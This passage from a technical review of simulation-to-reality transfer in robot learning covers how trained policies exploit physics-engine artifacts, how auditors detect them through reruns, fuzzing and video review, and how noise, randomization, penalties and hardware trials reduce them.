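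Raising the number of solver iterations works the same way. If a robot walks at 1.2 meters per second with 50 iterations but 0.9 with 200, part of its speed came from contacts or joints that the solver hadn't finished correcting. The auditor can also log how far the two sides of each joint drift apart.

A score that passes all these checks may still depend on a wrong physics model. Refinement brings the calculation closer to the engine's own equations, but those equations may be incomplete. Erez and colleagues found that PhysX and Havok, another game engine, ignored Coriolis forces, which arise when rotating parts move relative to each other. A smaller time step would not have restored those forces, nor would it correct the error from a square friction limit.

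### Switching models and removing the artifact

To check for errors in the simulator's equations, an auditor has to change the equations. Some engines offer both a pyramid and a round friction cone, so the auditor can switch the friction law and keep everything else the same. Otherwise the auditor has to run the policy in another engine, which changes many things at once. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes ODE, Bullet and PhysX as engines designed mainly for animation and games, which often simplify contact, and says that MuJoCo and Drake enforce the full friction cone. Moving the policy between these two groups therefore reveals more about the effect of friction than moving it within one group.

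The artifact removal test, which reruns the frozen policy from the same starting states without the artifact, is the most direct, but it needs a suspect. If removal also makes the task harder for everyone, a control policy that never trained with the artifact can show by how much:

D = [J_with(π) − J_without(π)] − [J_with(κ) − J_without(κ)],

where π is the suspect policy and κ the control. For the navigation policies that Kadian and colleagues tested in furnished buildings, switching off wall sliding gives D = 0.27 − 0.17 = 0.10 in SPL. So most of the loss also hit policies that had trained without sliding. The control should match the suspect in every other way, which those policies did not.

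Replacing an artifact with behavior measured on hardware is better than deleting it, because the simulation may be just as unrealistic without it. Some artifacts, such as soft contact, can't be deleted, but the auditor can reduce them in stages. If the policy's score falls steadily as the floor gets stiffer, this suggests that the policy depends on the softness, while a sudden failure at the first change may only mean that the policy is fragile.

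A policy that passes doesn't need that artifact, but it may use another one that nobody thought to remove.

### What tests of engines have found

Most of the published numbers come from tests of physics engines, not policies. *Dojo* describes a test in which a simulated humanoid floated without ground or gravity and moved its joints at random for one second. Its momentum should have stayed constant, and so should its energy after the motors stopped. Both drifted in MuJoCo. In the Dojo engine, momentum stayed constant to the limits of computer arithmetic, and energy oscillated slightly without drifting over 100 seconds. Smaller time steps reduced the oscillation.

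Erez and colleagues got more mixed results. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator conserved energy best by orders of magnitude, but ODE did very well on angular momentum. Engines that track each body separately conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, and their accuracy improved with larger time steps. Runge-Kutta again did better than Euler methods in SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test*, which drops a simulated four-legged robot through the air. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, energy rose slightly over time because of errors in the contact impulses.

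Engine developers ran each of these comparisons, and their own engine usually performed well. The engines have also changed since. The results are more useful as evidence that conservation errors are common and measurable than as a current ranking.

Fuzzing searches for errors by feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Xiao and colleagues built a fuzzer for four engines that also compute gradients, the slopes a training method uses to adjust a motion. Without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. The fuzzer therefore altered a starting state slightly, then followed the engine's gradients to try to make the original and altered versions end in the same state. If the final states matched while the starting states still differed, the simulated motion was wrong, and if the final states never matched, the gradients were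 wrong.

Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) triggered an error. The researchers regard 341 of these as possible false alarms. Many of the others were gradient errors, which can misdirect training but which a finished policy can't exploit.

One bug in Nimble, a physics engine from Stanford, looks exploitable. When several objects collided at the same moment, the engine applied each impulse twice. Xiao and colleagues write that this doubled the total momentum, but if the impulses on the two bodies were equal and opposite, doubling them would leave total momentum unchanged. For example, a ball moving at 1 meter per second that hits an identical ball at rest should stop and pass on all its speed. With a doubled impulse, it bounces back at 1 meter per second and the other ball leaves at 2. The total momentum is the same as before the collision but the energy is five times as high, so an audit that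 checked only total momentum would miss the bug.

In Brax, the fuzzer found contact that the engine registered only at the end of each step. A user had independently hit the same error and blamed it for poor training results, so the artifact seems to have hurt the policy in that case. The method assumes no friction, so it can't test the grip that walking and grasping depend on. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes fuzzers that test the robot's own software, such as RoboFuzz, which can look for violations of real-world constraints.

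Fuzzing and policy training both try huge numbers of motions, but a fuzzer records any violation, while training keeps only those that raise the reward. An engine can therefore have thousands of known errors that no policy for a given task would use. A policy may also reach a rare state that random inputs don't.

### Spotting impossible motion on video

People often notice exploits by watching recordings, and a model that processes video could do this for thousands of runs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, tested this approach on 1,000 video game clips, half of which showed a physics error. Objects that defied gravity made up 40% of the errors, and failed collisions made up 13%. The best method classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

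That is too unreliable for screening. If one clip in 20 were faulty and the method did equally well on faulty and sound clips, nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The methods used older models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and current ones probably do better. But most of the faulty clips came from YouTube and Reddit, where people post glitches that are easy to see. A robot that gets 10% too much grip looks normal on video, but a log of its contact forces would show the excess.

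None of these studies measures how many policy exploits an audit catches. Researchers would need to test an audit on a mix of policies with confirmed exploits and policies that work on hardware, then count the exploits it misses and the working policies it rejects. The table is therefore based on how each artifact works, not on measured detection rates.

| Artifact | Check on the recorded motion | Rerun that tests it |
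|---|---|---|
| Sliding along walls | Distance moved while touching a wall | Use the real robot's response to a collision |
| Overlapping bodies | Penetration depth, from the original shapes | Stiffen contacts and include ignored pairs |
| Objects that pass through thin ones | Path between successive positions | Shorten the time step or turn on continuous collision detection |
| Kicks out of an overlap | Energy balance | Limit the separation speed |
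| Too much diagonal grip | Ratio of sideways to normal force | Switch to a round friction cone |
| Creeping or vibrating feet | Foot slip and work done by friction | Change contact softness and damping |
| Energy from the integrator | Energy balance in flight | Halve the time step |
| Unfinished solver corrections | Drift between the two sides of a joint | Raise the number of iterations |
| Overpowered motors | Torque-speed curve, total power, root-mean-square torque | Use a measured motor model |
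| Instant motor response | Share of the command above the motor's bandwidth | Add the measured lag and delay |
| Errors of a learned simulator | Position changes against predicted speeds | Run the policy in the system that the network imitates |
| Cues in rendered images | None of these | Change the renderer or move the cue |
| Wrong mass or friction coefficient | None, unless someone measures the real value | Use the measured value |

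## Training methods that make artifacts less useful

Developers can also change training so that exploiting an artifact earns less reward. Noise and randomization make the artifact unreliable, penalties subtract reward when the policy exploits it, and more accurate physics models remove it. A few hardware trials during training can show which simulated behavior the real robot can't reproduce.

### Three noise levels on a Khepera

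In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how much noise a simulation should contain. They simulated the Khepera robot from measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved small neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimeter square arena without hitting four cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena.

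The researchers simulated the robot's sensors and motors with three levels of noise: none, the level they had measured on the real robot, and twice that level. They did five runs for each task and noise level, then tested the resulting 30 controllers on the real Khepera. They scored each controller out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation (quality) and, separately, for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation (match). The table gives the average scores.

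| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level did best on every count. The marks were subjective, though, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the noise level from the judges. Individual match scores also overlapped, ranging from 4 to 8 without noise, 6 to 10 with measured noise, and 2 to 8 with doubled noise.

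One controller trained without noise in simulation learned to turn exactly ninety degrees each time, which took the simulated robot around the room indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this circuit and eventually hit things, because its network did not respond to obstacles on one side.

One lamp-seeking controller trained with doubled noise relied on that noise to move forward. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and their readings usually fell in the lowest band of the network's input, too low to drive the robot forward. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band at once, and the robot advanced. The real Khepera jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match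 score of 2 was the lowest of all 30.

This controller clearly relied on the noise, but this seems to have been uncommon. The other nine controllers trained with doubled noise were just less noisy or less responsive on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues don't report rerunning the lamp-seeker in simulation with the measured noise, which would have been an easy artifact removal test. They base their explanation on how the controller's network worked, and its failure on the real robot fits that explanation.

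The form of the noise matters as well as its size. If eight sensors have independent errors, a policy can average their readings and cut the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Averaging doesn't remove a change in room lighting that shifts all eight readings together. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports that controllers transferred better when the simulated noise was partly shared between sensors.

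### When an unreliable exploit still pays

Domain randomization applies the same idea to masses, friction and other physical parameters. Training then maximizes the average score over many simulations, so an exploit has to earn more where it works than it loses where it fails. If it gains g in a fraction p of the simulations and loses l in the rest, it still pays when

pg > (1 − p)l, or p > l/(g + l).

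Suppose vibrating its feet makes a robot 0.5 meters per second faster on soft simulated floors and 1 meter per second slower on stiff ones. Training will favor the vibration if more than two thirds of the floors are soft. Randomization therefore has to make the exploit fail often enough, or badly enough, that the losses outweigh the gains.

This calculation assumes that the policy can't distinguish between the floors. Many current policies take a history of joint positions and commands as input, from which they can estimate friction or mass. Such a policy could vibrate its feet only on soft floors, and the exploit would then raise its average reward even if soft floors were rare. The history also helps the policy adapt to real differences, so removing it would make the policy less adaptable.

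### Changing a parameter or changing the equation

The main limit of randomization is that varying a parameter doesn't change the equation that contains it. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* gives a good example. Its researchers trained policies for Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram robot with six legs. They first randomized the motors' rotor inertia, viscous friction and controller gains. Viscous friction resists motion with a torque of

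τ = −Bq′,

where q′ is the joint's speed and B a constant. At rest this torque is zero, whatever the value of B. With static friction of 2 newton-meters, the real joint ignores a torque of 1 newton-meter that would move the simulated one, and no choice of B corrects this.

The robot performed satisfactorily only after the researchers added static friction to the simulation and randomized its strength. They had to know, or guess, which term was missing. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) similarly criticize Jakobi's method for offering no general procedure for choosing what to randomize and how. They consider this choice especially hard for legged robots.

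Sampling more simulations, as SPOTA does, doesn't change the simulator's physics equations. Training in several physics engines, as PolySim does, varies the equations that differ between those engines. Applying random joint torques can imitate some forces that an engine leaves out.

### The price of a wide range

Training over a wide range of parameters can also make a policy perform worse on the one robot that will use it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured this effect with two simulated pendulums, one for training and one standing in for the real system. The stand-in had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while both values were initially 1.0 in the training simulation.

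Policies trained on the assumed parameter values had an average score of −771, where scores closer to zero are better. Randomizing both parameters from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that included the true values, gave −749, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Estimating the parameters from ten short recordings of the target pendulum raised the score to −344. With any number of recordings, training at the estimated values scored higher than randomizing around them.

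Measurement worked better than randomization here, but the conditions were ideal for measurement because the two pendulums used the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar say their finding doesn't extend to missing friction, gear play, delays or contact effects. Wide randomization did help in their test with a larger initial error and no recordings. Its weaker results elsewhere may also be partly due to too little training, since a policy that has to handle many pendulums may need longer to learn.

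Researchers disagree about how common randomization still is. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls it widely adopted, but Morgenstein and colleagues write that it has "fallen out of practice" because too much of it makes policies overcautious. They say teams now put more effort into measuring the robot. That may be true of some humanoid teams, but it is too broad, since the TOCABI humanoid and the ReDex robot hand, both from 2026, trained with randomized physical properties, delays or noise.

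### Penalties and learned corrections

A penalty discourages an exploit only if it is larger than the extra reward the exploit brings. For example, if a policy gains 5 points by letting simulated objects overlap by 4 millimeters, a penalty of 1 point per millimeter still leaves it 1 point ahead. IndustReal's penetration weighting reduces the whole reward as overlap grows, instead of subtracting a fixed amount per millimeter.

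Penalties can also rule out behavior that would have worked. The simulated six-legged robot Saturn Lite hopped on all its legs at once when trained with a reward like those used for four-legged robots. Its developers wanted it to alternate between two groups of three legs, so they rewarded that gait and discouraged using one group more than the other. They don't report testing whether the hopping depended on an artifact, so there is no evidence that the new reward removed an exploit.

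Developers can instead correct the simulator with data from the robot. The Saturn Lite team trained a neural network to imitate the real motors. They recorded the training data while the robot walked backward, because it fell when walking forward. A policy trained with this motor model walked steadily on flat ground but failed on stairs. The recordings may not have included the motor loads that occur on stairs, though the model could have had other faults.

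*Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) describes SimGAN, which keeps the simulator's physics equations but lets a neural network set their contact and motor parameters from moment to moment. A simulated motor can then become weaker as it speeds up. Training rewards the network for producing motion that another network can't distinguish from recordings of the target system.

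Parameters that vary with the robot's state can partly make up for a missing term. For example, if B equals f/|q′|, the viscous friction equation gives a constant resistance f in either direction, as dry friction does on a moving joint.

But this flexibility could create new artifacts. Suppose the network gives a springy floor a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter while a foot sinks in by 1 centimeter, and 12,000 while it comes back out. The floor then absorbs 0.5 joules and returns 0.6. Equations with changing parameters therefore don't guarantee conservation of energy, although Jiang and Tan say that the equations keep the simulation consistent with such laws.

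SimGAN used less than ten minutes of data to produce policies that outperformed those from domain randomization. But the researchers had little access to robots in 2020, so they used a second simulation as the "real" system, with changes such as a soft floor or a heavier leg. The results show that the method can correct known kinds of mismatch, but they don't show how well it works on hardware.

### Predicting which simulated gaits to trust

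The transferability approach of Mouret, Koos and Doncieux uses a few hardware trials to steer the search away from behavior the simulator gets wrong. Their main test used a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined its gait, and the score was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

Optimizing in simulation alone produced gaits that covered 1,294 millimeters in simulation but only 411 on the robot, averaged over ten runs. Each gait was set by only two numbers, so the researchers could run 5,500 gaits in simulation and 5,500 on the robot to map where the results differed. The simulation had four main groups of high-scoring gaits, while the robot apparently had one. Many gaits still covered more than 900 millimeters in both.

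The researchers concluded that the simulator was accurate for some gaits, and that a search should stay among those. Their method works as follows:

1. Evolve 40 gaits in simulation, with two goals: a long distance and a close predicted match between the simulated and real motion.
2. Every 20 generations, run on the robot the gait that differs most from the others.
3. Measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path, and update the predictions.
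4. After 200 generations, choose the gait that covers the most distance among those whose predicted match exceeds a set threshold.

This takes about ten hardware trials. To predict the match for an untested gait, the method averages the results of the tested ones and gives similar gaits more weight. In a common form, the prediction is

T(b) = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖b − bᵢ‖²,

where Tᵢ is the measured match in trial i. Here b and bᵢ describe the simulated behavior of the untested and tested gaits by distance covered, average body height and final heading.

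Predicting a mismatch between simulation and reality can be easier than predicting a robot's speed, because a simple rule may be enough. Mouret and colleagues note that many simulated robots jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. A predictor that uses the body's height as an input could learn to predict a mismatch for any gait that rises above a certain level, without identifying which contact error caused the jump.

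The chosen gaits performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot. They covered more distance on the robot than gaits from other methods, which included optimizing directly on hardware with 20 trials and adjusting a simulated gait with ten further steps on the robot. The method did not find the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimeters. A second experiment, in which a small wheeled e-puck robot navigated a T-shaped maze, gave similar results. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) later used the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits.

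The hardware evidence is strong for a method of this age, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected gaits were exploits. The predictor also rejects gaits that do better in reality than in simulation, because it measures only how much the two differ. A neural-network policy can behave in far more ways than a gait defined by two numbers, so three measurements of its behavior could easily miss an exploit. The search might then favor the exploit because the predictor overestimated how closely simulation would match reality.

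### Repairing a robot hand

Hardware trials can also supply new training data. In ReDex, Li and colleagues repaired their robot-hand policies by having a person guide individual fingers as the policy ran. Selecting a finger with the keyboard made it soft enough to move by hand, while the policy kept control of the others. A new policy then learned to imitate the successful corrected runs, including the forces the fingertips measured.

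The 30 training runs for flipping a box included 2.4 minutes of human guidance, all of it to the thumb. Guiding the full motion by hand took 13.2 minutes for the same number of runs. Both figures leave out failed attempts and time spent resetting the object. The original policy flipped the box in 4 of 25 trials, and the new policy flipped it in 20. Two earlier methods, which kept the original policy and added learned corrections to its commands, succeeded in 3 and 1 of 25 trials.

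Some of the improvement came from touch sensing. In a separate test with ten trials for each version, policies that learned only the corrected motions succeeded four times, those that also received fingertip forces succeeded six times, and the complete method succeeded nine times. Ten trials per version are too few to measure each part's contribution precisely.

The repair also doesn't change the simulator, so a policy trained there for another task could make the same contact errors. Each object needed its own repaired policy, and the researchers tested only two tasks on one type of hand. Still, ReDex can help when nobody knows which simulated contact property is wrong, because a person can correct the failure without identifying its cause.

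### The case against realistic training on Apollo

Making the training simulation more realistic can also make the task harder to learn. Morgenstein and colleagues, most of whom work at the humanoid robot maker Apptronik, argue that this problem gets worse as robots get larger.

Early in training, a policy tries random target angles for the joints. In a light robot, this causes a rapid stutter that soon turns into quick steps and helps the robot learn to stand. A heavy robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up. Scaling every dimension of a robot by a factor c multiplies its mass by c³ and the required stiffness by c⁴, but multiplies the available motor torque by only about c³. The same random change in a target angle therefore uses about twice as large a share of the torque in a robot twice the size.

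Random commands push a large robot's motors to their limits more often, and the policy learns less from each attempt. Lower stiffness makes learning easier, but the resulting policy transfers poorly. The paper gives a reason why learning might slow down, but includes no experiment that measures the slowdown.

They also describe simulator lock-in. A team spends months matching one simulator's friction, delays and motor behavior to the robot's. Repeating that work for another simulator often takes too much effort, so the team can study only what its chosen simulator supports. Lock-in would also make it harder to evaluate policies across simulators, because a second simulator would not be tuned as carefully.

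Training for the Apollo robot had two stages. The first policy learned the motion in an idealized Isaac Lab simulation with low stiffness, no joint friction, and no limits on torque or speed. Alongside it, a neural network learned to predict the robot's next joint positions and body motion. A second policy then learned to make the motion realistic in MuJoCo by following those predictions, with the same stiffness settings as the real robot.

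One method lets a first policy use artifacts to learn a motion, then trains a second, final policy to imitate that motion without them. If the first policy swung a leg with impossible motor power, the second would have to find another way to make the motion, or fail to follow it. The method is less suitable when the motion itself is impossible, because the second policy then earns reward for imitating something no real robot can do.

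Morgenstein and colleagues report that the second policy works on the real Apollo without further training, but they give no success rates. They also don't compare it with a policy trained in MuJoCo from the start, so it is unclear how much the easier first stage helped.
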